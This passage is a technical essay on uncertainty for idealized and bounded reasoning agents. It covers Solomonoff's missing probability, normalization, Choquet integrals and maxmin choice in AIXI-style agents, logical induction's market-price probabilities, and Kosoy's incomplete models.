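Equating the end of the sequence with the end of the agent is a further assumption. A program that prints a simple string and then stops is short, so missing probability is concentrated at points that are easy to describe, such as after exactly a million bits, whether or not anything dangerous happens there. An agent can also expect its own destruction without expecting the sequence to end. A good model of the world might predict that a smashed camera will send a blank signal forever, and such a model loses no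 probability. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

### Rescaling the remaining predictions

Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, treated the missing probability as waste. His remedy, which other authors call Solomonoff normalization, divides the probability of each next bit by the total for both:

M′(x1) = M′(x) · M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

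The formula for x0 is analogous, and M′ gives the empty string a probability of 1. In the earlier example with a silent program, the mixture gave a probability of 1/2 that the next bit would be 1 and 1/4 that it would be 0. Dividing both by their sum, 3/4, gives 2/3 and 1/3, which is what the agent would have predicted if the silent program had not been in the mixture. In the payoff example, normalization turns the semimeasure into a fair coin, and the expectation rises to 0.5.

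Solomonoff knew of other ways to normalize but chose this one because it makes M′(x) as large as possible relative to M(x), which gives the smallest bound on the total prediction error.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) later gave a more striking argument for normalization in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern, the even bits are easy to predict. Solomonoff's convergence guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires a computable source for the whole sequence, but they proved that the normalized mixture M′ still learns the pattern. More generally, if a computable rule correctly predicts infinitely many of the bits and makes no prediction about the rest, the probability that M′ gives to the correct bit converges to 1 wherever the rule applies. The plain mixture can fail even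 on the repeated bits. On some sequences that follow the pattern, its probability for the correct even bit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

Their proof also shows how much probability can go missing. For any number n, a program can build a string while approximating M from below. Whenever the probability of one of the current string's two continuations rises above 2^(−n), the program appends the opposite bit. Each step leaves behind more than 2^(−n) of the total probability, so the string stops growing after finitely many steps. The two continuations of the final string, z, have a combined probability of at most 2 × 2^(−n). But the program is short, since writing n into it takes only about 2 log n bits, so M(z) is at least some constant divided by n². When n is large, nearly all the probability at z is therefore missing. Lattimore and colleagues string together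 pieces like z and double every bit to obtain a sequence on which the plain mixture fails.

The problem has a practical counterpart in classification, where a learner sees an image, predicts its label and then sees the next image. The labels may follow a simple rule even if no program could generate the images. Normalization doesn't make prediction harder to compute. The plain mixture's failure is mild, since on the sequence in the proof it always gives the correct bit a probability above some positive constant. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the positive result to rules that give only the odds of a bit, but for a predictor whose missing probability is assigned in a different way, by an oracle.

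The main objection to normalization is that there are many ways to do it. Suppose two hypotheses each have half of the current weight. Under hypothesis A, the next bit is 1 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the sequence stops. Under hypothesis B, the next bit is certain to be 0. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 1/4 and 0 a probability of 1/2, which Solomonoff's method rescales to 1/3 and 2/3. But an agent could also normalize each hypothesis before averaging. The next bit would then be certain to be 1 under hypothesis A, and the average would be 1/2 for each bit.

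Solomonoff's method takes weight away from a hypothesis that has missing probability, and the alternative doesn't. The definition of the mixture doesn't determine which is correct. Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's version the most attractive, but agree that it is not unique. Campbell also reports the mathematician Robert Solovay's objection that, for every method of normalizing, there is some sequence whose relative probabilities the method changes without limit. Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical method, let alone one whose result a program could approximate from below.

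### The core of a semimeasure

An agent that treats stopping as death has a single probability distribution, in which death is a possible event. An agent that normalizes also has a single distribution, so both agents' uncertainty is entirely Bayesian.

Wyeth and Hutter's alternative is to treat the programs as sources of predictions, without assuming that the world is one of them. On this view, when a program stops printing, its predictions end but the world continues. The mixture still gives probabilities for the next bit, based on the programs that continue, but it doesn't determine how to divide the missing probability.

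To turn this into a credal set, they first extend the semimeasure from strings to general events, such as "the payoff is at least 0.7". They prove that every semimeasure ν with a total of 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary distribution P over both finite and infinite sequences. P assigns the missing probability at each finite string x to x itself, as if the sequence had ended there. The value of ν for an event A is the probability P assigns to the infinite sequences in A, plus the missing probability at every string whose continuations all belong to A.

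In the payoff example, P gives the empty string a probability of 1/2. Under ν, the events "the first bit is 0" and "the first bit is 1" each have a value of 1/4. The missing half counts towards neither, because either bit could come next. It does count towards "the first bit is 0 or 1", which has a value of 1.

The core of ν is the set of all ordinary distributions p over infinite sequences for which

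p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

So ν gives each event a minimum probability, and the core contains every distribution that meets all the minimums. In the payoff example, the probability that the first bit is 1 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, because each distribution keeps the half that ν distributes and can assign the missing half to any sequences. Probability that goes missing later, at a string x, can go only to sequences that begin with x.

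The core corresponds to the credal set for Ellsberg's urn. The 30 red balls correspond to the probability that ν distributes, and the 60 balls of undisclosed colour to the probability that it loses. At a string like z in the proof about repeated bits, ν loses almost all the probability, so the probability of the next bit could be nearly anything from 0 to 1.

### The Choquet integral

The agent still needs a way to evaluate a payoff. For an ordinary distribution p and a payoff f that is never negative, the expected payoff is the area under the curve that gives, for each amount b, the probability that f is at least b. For example, if a bet pays $1 or $3 with equal probability, the curve's height is 1 for b up to $1 and 1/2 for b above $1 and up to $3. The area is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2, so the expected payoff is $2.

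The Choquet integral, named after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet, uses the same area with ν in place of p:

∮ f dν = ∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards.

A second term covers negative payoffs. In the payoff example, the payoff is at least b with probability 1 − b under an ordinary fair coin. For any b above 0, ν gives this event half that probability, (1 − b)/2. The region under this line is a triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 1/2, so the Choquet integral is 0.25.

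That is also the worst case. For bounded payoffs and semimeasures of this kind, a theorem published by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler in 1995 implies that the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation of any distribution in the core:

∮ f dν = min ∫ f dp, over all p in the core of ν.

The expectation is lowest when all the missing probability goes to the worst available continuation. Here that is 000…, which pays 0, so the expectation is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The expectation is highest when the missing half goes to 111…, which pays 1, giving 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Normalization corresponds to a distribution between these two, with an expectation of 0.5. Leaving the missing probability open therefore gives the agent an interval from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent that maximizes the Choquet integral follows the maxmin rule.

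Wyeth and Hutter prove another identity that makes the result look less Knightian. The Choquet integral is also an ordinary expectation under P if the agent values each broken-off history at the utility of its worst continuation. Suppose the agent's lowest probability is 25% for a first bit of 1 and 25% for a first bit of 0. If it can bet on either bit or take a gamble with a known 40% chance of the same prize, it takes the gamble, so it prefers known chances, as Ellsberg's players do. A Bayesian who gives the sequence a 50% chance of ending at once, and who expects to lose either bet if it does, makes the same choices.

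The two agents differ over a bet on "0 or 1". The maxmin agent is sure of winning, while the Bayesian expects to lose half the time if an empty sequence loses this bet too. To imitate the maxmin agent fully, the Bayesian has to count an empty sequence as a loss for each single bet but as a win for the combined one. This is natural if the missing probability represents ignorance about the next bit, though strange if it represents the chance that the sequence ends.

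The identity also explains why the maxmin rule was already present in AIXI. When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation of any history is a reward of 0 forever, the same as death. The usual value function, which counts every reward received before a break, then equals the Choquet integral of the total reward. Standard AIXI therefore acts the same whether it is described as expecting to die or as preparing for the worst.

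### An environment where the reading decides the choice

The two descriptions differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at each step and receives a reward equal to the action's number. Action 1 is safe, but each time the agent chooses action 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t).

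A policy of always choosing action 1 never causes any missing probability, so its value is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 however we interpret missing probability. If a policy always chooses action 2, the environment gives a reward at step t with probability 2^(−t), and the policy's value depends on what happens otherwise.

If stopping means death, the agent gets 2 at each step while the environment runs and nothing afterwards. The value is the sum of 2 × 2^(−t) × 2^(−t) over t ≥ 1, which is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

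If the agent doesn't know what follows a break and assumes the worst, it still expects the minimum reward of 1 at every step, plus an extra 1 for as long as the environment runs. The value is the sum of 2^(−t) × (1 + 2^(−t)), which is (1/2 + 1/4 + …) + (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

If the agent normalizes, the break never happens. The reward is 2 at every step, and the value is 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2.

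| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards after a break | Risky policy | Safe policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | None | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Ignorance, with the maxmin rule | 1 at every step | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| Defect, removed by normalization | No break | 2 | 1 | Risky |

The agent has the same evidence and the same semimeasure in all three rows, so its choice depends entirely on the interpretation. The pessimistic agent takes the risk because even the worst reward it considers possible is as good as the safe policy's reward.

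The maxmin value therefore depends on the list of possible rewards. If the list also included 0, the worst continuation would give no reward, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 again, and the agent would choose safety. Its choice would change even though no action in this environment ever gives a reward of 0.

The death reading is sensitive to adding a constant to every reward. If we subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1, so the safe policy is worth −2. If stopping is death, the risky policy is worth −1/3, and the agent switches to it to escape further losses. Under the maxmin rule, the risky policy is worth 4/3 − 3 = −5/3, still 1/3 better than the safe one, because the value of the worst continuation also falls by 3. Under normalization, the risky policy is worth −1, and the preference is again unchanged.

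### What a program can approximate

The pessimistic value has an advantage in computability, which surprised Wyeth and Hutter. Their theorem assumes a nonnegative utility function on infinite histories that a program can approximate from below. The function must also be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. If a program can also approximate from below the probabilities that the environment and the agent's policy produce together, then it can approximate the policy's Choquet value from below. If it can approximate the environment's probabilities from below, then it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below.

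If the utility function is continuous, a best policy exists. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and gets utility 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t and 0 if it never does. Pressing one step later always gives slightly more utility, but never pressing gives none, so no policy is best. This utility function isn't continuous, because a history in which the agent presses the button after a billion steps is the same for those billion steps as one in which it never does, yet the first has utility almost 1 and the second has utility 0.

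The payoff example shows where the approximation from below comes from. Before the first bit, the agent's guaranteed minimum payoff is 0. A first bit of 1 raises the minimum to 1/2, and ν gives that bit a probability of 1/4, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. A second bit of 1 raises the minimum by another 1/4. The two strings ending in that bit, 01 and 11, each have a probability of 1/8, so the contribution is 2 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/16. The third bit contributes 1/32, and so on, for a total of 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 0.25. The minimum never falls as the history gets longer, so every term is a product of nonnegative numbers that a program can approximate from below.

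An agent that treats stopping as death may assign any value to a history x that breaks off, and it then needs the probability of stopping at exactly that point, which is ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1). The estimates of all three terms rise as the computation proceeds, so the estimated difference can rise or fall. For instance, an agent that cares only about whether the sequence ends before the first bit must start by assuming that it does, and lower its estimate whenever another program prints something. The agent can approach the true value only from above, because a program's silence never proves that it has stopped.

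The problem does not arise when rewards are never negative, and a program can then also approximate the death value from below. When negative rewards are possible, it generally can't. For example, reversing the signs of nonnegative rewards gives a value that a program can approximate from above but typically not from below.

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter had already shown that a program can converge on nearly optimal actions for AIXI using estimates that rise and fall. Approximation from below mainly helps prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, approaches the ideal agent as those limits grow, though this result still depends on the strength of the proof system.

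As with M's predictions, dividing by the probability of a history tends to destroy the property, but the agent can avoid the division. All the policies it compares share the same past, so dividing their values by the probability of that past wouldn't change their order. A policy that was best at the start remains best later, except after histories that had no chance of occurring.

Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They note that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that someone might still find a philosophical reason to prefer one method of normalization.

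Their Knightian uncertainty also differs from that of the 2014 proposal, which counted a program that never halts as utility 0. E(U) then had an exact value, and the agent was ignorant only of what its programs would do. An agent with an oracle for the halting problem could remove that ignorance. With the same oracle, an agent could learn which programs will print another bit after x, but not what the world does where the others print nothing more. The agent could drop those other programs, but that is normalization, which needs its own justification. On the ignorance reading, some Knightian uncertainty therefore remains even when every computation is complete. An agent without an oracle has both kinds of ignorance, because some of the programs that have printed nothing after x never will, and others have not printed their next bit yet.

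## The case for one probability covering both kinds

The 2014 proposal and Wyeth and Hutter's reading of missing probability both leave part of an agent's uncertainty without a probability. Many Bayesians see no need for this. They think an agent should assign a probability to each possible output of an unfinished computation, just as it does for a coin toss, then average over all the possibilities and act on that average.

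*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose output might depend on an unseen coin toss or on whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Someone who has to bet on the output needs a price in either case, and 1/2 seems sensible for both.

### Betting on a remote digit of pi

The standard theory allows the first 1/2 and forbids the second. Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg's urn challenges, raised this problem in 1967. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of pi can obey the axioms only by computing it, even if the computation costs more than they could win. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

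The trouble comes from the law that a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that, because every statement implies every mathematical truth, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the right digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

The usual defence of the laws of probability does not help here. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that an agent who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent is willing to sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If it is 7, the agent is certain to lose 90 cents. But a bookie only has to know the digit to arrange this. The philosopher Ellery Eells concluded in 1990 that de Finetti's standard was implausibly strong, since an agent could meet it only by knowing every logical truth.

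The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950 and proposed a weaker standard of coherence for limited reasoners. Good later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player can see the whole board, yet their estimate of the chance of winning changes as they analyze the position.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, 1967, by replacing logical possibility with whatever a particular person has not yet ruled out. If someone knows A and knows that A implies B, but has not put the two together, it is still possible for that person that B is false. Once they derive B, they can condition on it as they would on an observation. A finished calculation then counts as evidence, which is most of what is required to treat both kinds of uncertainty with one probability.

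### Three ways to justify a number

*What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2012) discusses three strategies for a Bayesian who wants to keep a probability of 1/10 for the digit. In one example, a point lands at random in a circle, with every part equally likely. If the radius is 1, the circle has area π and the largest square that fits inside it has area 2, so the point lands in the square with probability 2/π. Someone who knows only that π begins 3.14159 can place this probability between about 0.636618 and 0.636620.

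This is clearly risk by Knight's 1921 test, because the chance follows from the symmetry of the set-up. The person still has an interval instead of a number only because they haven't finished the arithmetic.

One strategy is to replace the mathematical quantity with a random one. The person could throw many points into the circle and count how many land in the square, and ordinary statistics applies to the count. This is a poor way to learn about π, because reducing the standard error to one millionth would take about 230 billion points, and the first six digits already give roughly that precision. The original problem also returns, because anyone who treats the count as evidence about π has to assign probabilities to values that π cannot have. For the remote digit, the substitute might be a digit at a random position in a long stretch of π. A probability of 1/10 may be right for that substitute,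 but the bet was on the digit at the original position.

Another strategy, Hacking's, is to require coherence only with the logic that the person has worked through, but this permits too many answers. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the law about implications until someone proves them leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Under Hacking's requirement, someone who has proved nothing about the digit can give 7 a probability of either 1/10 or 9/10.

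The remaining strategy is to accept that a limited agent will be incoherent and measure by how much, for instance by the guaranteed loss per dollar staked. If the digit is 7, an agent who sells the $1 ticket for 10 cents loses 90 cents, and an agent who sells it for 90 cents loses 10 cents. The second agent scores better, even if its price was a guess. Nobody can calculate this score without knowing the digit, so the agent can't use it to choose a price.

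An agent can detect some incoherence without knowing the answer, though. Suppose it pays 12 cents for each of ten tickets, one for every possible digit. It spends $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. The agent could have noticed this mistake, but it could not have noticed that its price for 7 was too low. A useful standard would penalize only errors the agent could have noticed.

### Averaging over one's own doubt

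Savage had earlier argued that doubt about a probability never needs separate treatment, crediting the argument to the mathematician Max Woodbury. He was responding to people who wanted to attach second-order probabilities to their probabilities. Suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The agent's probability of heads is then 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.5, and it should bet as it would on a coin it knew to be fair. Doubts about the second-order probabilities could be averaged in the same way.

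The extra layer does affect how the agent learns. After ten heads in a row, the agent with the doubtful coin raises its probability of another head to almost 0.6, while the agent that knows the coin is fair stays at 0.5. One distribution over both the coin's bias and its tosses produces this behaviour, so explaining why some probabilities are firmer than others doesn't require Knightian uncertainty.

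For the circle, the person could treat the unknown digits of π as equally likely and average over the interval, which gives about 0.636619. But the argument is weaker here than for the coin, whose chance of heads might be 0.4 or 0.6. Only one value of 2/π is possible, and a coherent second-order distribution would give it all the weight. Woodbury's argument shows that an agent with probabilities for how its calculation will turn out also has a single overall probability, but not how a limited agent can have such probabilities or why it must. Cuzzolin's gambler has no probabilities for the ten doors and so can't compute an average.

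### Having to act anyway

In the 2014 online discussion, the Bayesian side argued that "Knightian uncertainty" is a single label for different ordinary limitations of a bounded reasoner. The reasoner can fail at prediction because the truth is something it never thought of, or at introspection because it cannot turn a vague feeling into a precise number.

The probability that medicine will have a cure for Alzheimer's disease in seventy years may depend on inventions nobody has yet imagined. A bounded Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and ask whether such surprises would, on average, make a cure more or less likely. If they have no reason to expect either, they leave their estimate unchanged but expect to revise it a great deal over the years. That expectation is a reason to gather information, keep options open and postpone commitments, which is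 much of the caution people hope to get from Knightian uncertainty.

A similar answer applies when people cannot find a probability by introspection. Someone may be happy to date a dinosaur fossil to within a million years but refuse to name the exact year. If something important depended on naming the year, they would still do best to name one. Every decision, including a decision to wait, is a bet of some kind, so a person who has to choose must eventually reduce all their uncertainty to something they can act on.

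This argument is persuasive about imprecision, but an agent doesn't need a single probability to act. An agent that follows the maxmin rule uses the whole interval to choose an action. To rule out such an agent, the Bayesian has to show separately that maxmin is a bad decision rule.

Program D from the four-program example doesn't quite fit either kind of failure. D never halts, but the agent's theory contains no proof of this. The agent has considered both that D halts and that it doesn't, and can state exactly what it knows, but it lacks a deduction. The unifying view needs a method that produces probabilities when a deduction is unfinished, and a reason to trust those probabilities.

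### Probabilities as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues supply such a method, which they call logical induction. They treat every sentence of a formal language as a stock whose shares are worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. This price, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's probability that the sentence φ is true. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems and adds them to a list.

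Traders bet against the reasoner. A trader is a program that receives the price history each day and issues orders. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

We value a trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all labellings and all days, these values never fall below some fixed floor but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a computable market that no efficient trader can exploit.

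Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5 and then makes 50 cents a day forever. The trader can exploit this market, so its prices don't qualify.

A price of 10 cents for a bet on a single digit of pi does not break this rule. A trader that knows the digit makes 90 cents only once, and the market becomes exploitable only if an efficient program can keep finding mispriced sentences. Savage's bettor can therefore offer 1/10 without computing the digit, and the single fact that Eells's bookie relies on no longer makes the bettor exploitable.

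*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, states the main theorem that a logical inductor exists for every process of deduction. The construction requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys a stock at one price and sells it at another must do neither at some price in between. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders to one large combined trader and searches for prices that leave this combined trader nothing to gain.

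Without the restriction, some sentences would have no workable price. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader could profit every time by buying it whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling it otherwise.

Garrabrant and colleagues consider an endless series of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of pi is a 7. The positions grow so fast that nobody can compute the digit in the nth sentence by day n, though writing the sentence is easy. If no efficient method can pick out a subsequence in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to 10 cents. To see why, suppose the price were 15 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could sell a share on each of those days, pausing when necessary until earlier digits had been deduced. Each share's price moves to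 $0 or $1 once its digit is deduced, so the trader would pay out an average of 10 cents per share and keep 5. The result assumes that the digits are hard to predict in this way, which mathematicians have not proved.

This result bears on Knight's problem of deciding which cases are similar. A trader can bet using any efficient way of grouping sentences. If sentences in some group turned out true more often than their prices implied, and the truth came out in time for the trader to learn from it, the trader could profit. An inductor's prices must eventually prevent such profits for every efficient grouping, so nobody needs to choose the right class of comparable cases.

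The inductor can also use patterns that it cannot prove. Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no general proof of this exists. The inductor learns to give a probability near 1 to "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, possibly long before the program finishes. It also learns to give the three outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1. A limited agent can achieve this sort of coherence, which the agent with ten overpriced tickets lacked.

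### Quantities that no program can compute

The 2014 author doubted that an uncomputable quantity such as E(U) could get a single number. Logical induction addresses this doubt both by estimating the quantity and by replacing the mixture with another predictor.

For the first, Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for any quantity between 0 and 1 that the theory can prove to have exactly one value. The definition doesn't require a program that computes the quantity. On day n, the expectation of X is the average of the prices of n sentences:

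Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · Σ Pₙ("X > i/n"), summed over i from 0 to n − 1.

If "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" are priced at $1, $0.80, $0.40 and $0.20 on day 4, the expectation of X that day is their average, 2.4/4 = 0.6. Chaitin's Ω, the chance that a random program halts, is uncomputable, but a theory such as ZFC can define it, so an inductor based on ZFC has an expectation for Ω every day.

These expectations converge because the prices converge. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices, written P∞, also satisfy the laws of probability.

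The single number can be wrong in the limit, however. Let program D search for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is sound, it can prove neither that D halts nor that D runs forever. The price of "D halts" cannot fall to zero. If it did, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on a share when the price dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 but would collect unlimited shares, each worth $1 under a labelling that the deduction never rules out. The inductor does learn not to expect such a program to halt for a very long time, but it never becomes certain that D won't halt.

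So P∞("D halts") is some number q strictly between 0 and 1. In the four-program example, the proof that C never halts left an interval from 0.35 to 0.475, and the true expectation was 0.35. If D's halting would have a utility of 1, the inductor's expectation converges to 0.35 + q/8. A sure 0.4 would be the better choice, but the inductor's limiting expectation favors it only if q is less than 0.4. The criterion doesn't determine q, and inductors built from different lists of traders can converge to different values of it, just as different universal machines give different weights to the same program.

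The limiting expectation of Ω is also too high. If a fraction x is below Ω, enough programs eventually halt to prove that Ω > x, so the price of "Ω > x" goes to $1. If x is slightly above Ω, Chaitin's theorem implies that the theory cannot refute "Ω > x", so the price stays above zero. The expectation therefore ends up above Ω, though still inside the provable interval, whereas the running total of programs that have halted converges to Ω.

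An inductor cannot be repaired to avoid all such errors. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski about ideal beliefs that a program can approximate. Such beliefs cannot do all three of the following: be weakly coherent, avoid certainty about unproven statements, and become certain of every true generalization as its instances are checked. "D never halts" is such a generalization, with one instance for each step of the program.

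For the second response, the agent could stop trying to estimate Solomonoff's mixture M and predict with P∞ instead. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, with no axioms about them, and let each stand for one bit of the agent's observations. Writing P∞(x) for the limiting probability that the first bits spell out the string x, they prove that

P∞(x) > C · M(x) for every string x,

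where C is a positive constant. This is the same kind of inequality that gave Solomonoff's mixture its guarantee. The total log loss of P∞ exceeds that of M by less than log(1/C) bits, however long the sequence is, so P∞ predicts every computable source about as well as M does.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. For example, P∞ assigns positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of arithmetic, while M assigns it zero. P∞ is also an ordinary probability distribution, so it has no missing probability to interpret.

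The theorem therefore refutes the claim that logical uncertainty works only for computable quantities, since a program produces prices that converge to P∞, which is uncomputable. The proposal's narrower point, that a single-number estimate of E(U) need not equal E(U), still holds. But the proposal's interval doesn't identify the true value either, and an agent that cannot prove where in the interval that value lies still has to choose.

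### Convergence without a rate

A more serious objection is that no agent ever reaches the limit. The criterion guarantees only what happens eventually, which implies little about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor is still an inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to zero on day 23, or for the first trillion days, and the market would still satisfy the criterion.

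They acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and has "poor convergence bounds". Restricting the traders to a narrower class, such as those with running times of at most n², would give a faster but less capable inductor. Another of their results implies that no such restriction can provide a computable rate of convergence for all sentences.

That result caps the limiting price of any sentence the theory cannot prove at 1 − C·2^(−k), where k is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is again a positive constant. If the theory can prove the sentence, the limiting price is exactly 1. The length of a program that contains the sentence's text gives an upper bound on k, so a minimum gap between the two cases can be calculated. If the rate of convergence were computable, one could wait until the price was certain to be less than half this gap from its limit,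 and then tell whether the sentence was provable. This procedure would solve the halting problem if applied to sentences of the form "program p halts".

A defender of the unifying view can reply that the criterion is a minimum standard. A particular inductor may do much better than the criterion requires, and an agent can check the inductor's record on questions that have since been settled. The inductor can also express doubt about its current prices without leaving probability theory, because it has beliefs about its future prices and learns to trust them more than its present ones. A price of 50 cents that it expects to move close to $0 or $1 by next year, after more computation, differs from one that it expects to last, just as the doubtful coin differs from the fair one.

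But those beliefs about future prices come with the same kind of guarantee, so they too may be badly wrong on the day the agent needs them. Solomonoff's guarantee was stronger in this respect, because it limits the total excess loss, including the loss from the first few predictions. P∞ inherits a bound of this form, but the bound doesn't apply to today's price, and the agent has to bet at that price.

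Savage's original request for a theory for weighing the effort of computing a digit against the value of the answer also remains unmet. An inductor assigns a price to the digit, but as Garrabrant and colleagues note, their algorithm does not decide what to think about. An agent that used it would still need another way to decide whether to accept the price of 10 cents or spend another hour calculating.

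## The case that a bounded agent's hypotheses must be incomplete

The 2014 proposal and logical induction both begin with a calculation that the agent has not finished, whereas the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy begins with an earlier step, the choice of hypotheses. An agent with limited computing power can use only hypotheses that it has enough power to work with, and computing the world would almost certainly take more. Kosoy therefore thinks the agent should use hypotheses that describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, and finishing more calculations would not remove it.

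### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Bayesian learning works well in such problems. If the prior gives the true environment any weight, the agent's predictions eventually match the environment's probabilities. Solomonoff proved a guarantee of this kind for computable sources.

If an agent's prior gives the true environment no weight, the agent may never predict well. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay on Kosoy's approach, gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, this agent gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the probability settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is a reasonable approximation.

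The agent's probability for heads never settles if the tosses come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After the run of 4 heads, the agent has seen 5 heads in 7 tosses and gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 2/3, just as 8 tails are about to begin. At the end of every later run, the agent again gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, so it favours the wrong side for about the first third of the next run.

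A Bayesian can repair this case by adding doubling runs to the hypotheses, and Solomonoff's mixture already includes them. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), Kosoy argues that a bounded agent can never add enough hypotheses. A forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses, because it has to work with all of them. The world contains the agent, and perhaps more complex agents too, so it takes more computation than the agent and therefore more than any of the agent's hypotheses. Even Solomonoff's ideal predictor has this limitation, because running it requires solving the halting problem, which none of its hypotheses can do.

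In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Kosoy described this as a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. Every hypothesis in a Bayesian agent's prior takes little computation, so the agent gives this belief a probability of 1, and no evidence can lower that probability.

A reader of the introductory essay objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it cannot compute. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The number is either the size of the largest group of points in which every two are joined by a line, or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that may choose the network can ask about a network of n points that are all joined to each other. The answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

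The reply was that such cases are contrived. It is extremely implausible that people could write down a feasibly learnable class of hypotheses that contains an exact description of the universe. Even in the example, the learner knows which function is right but still can't predict its value for a large, irregular network.

### Models of half a sequence

In the earlier sequence of repeated bits, the odd-numbered bits might follow no pattern the agent can model. In Kosoy's version on AXRP, the predictable half is always zero, and the other half might even encode the solution to the halting problem.

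A Bayesian who notices the repetition still needs a probability for each odd bit. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why an agent that allows for many distributions can't average them. Kosoy answered that any average makes definite predictions about the unrestricted bits. For instance, an agent that treats these bits as fair coin tosses is practically certain that about half of the next million will be ones, although nothing it knows supports this.

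The alternative is an incomplete model, which Kosoy defines as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. The model for this example contains every distribution under which each even bit is certain to repeat the bit before it. The set can be described in one line, although many of its members are uncomputable. Incomplete models can also set limits on probabilities. If a sensor has a 30% chance of reporting 0, 1 or 2 at random instead of the true state, each reading has a probability of at least 0.1, however the true state behaves. The model is the set of all distributions that meet this minimum.

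Kosoy's main theorem shows that any countable list of incomplete models, under some technical conditions on how each model responds to new data, has a suitable forecaster. If the true distribution belongs to one of the models, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. In the example, the forecaster becomes sure that the next even bit will repeat its predecessor, and that the same will happen any fixed number of places ahead. This holds even if an opponent chooses the odd bits after seeing each forecast. Kosoy calls this setting "partially realizable" because the source must fit some model on the list but may do anything that model allows.

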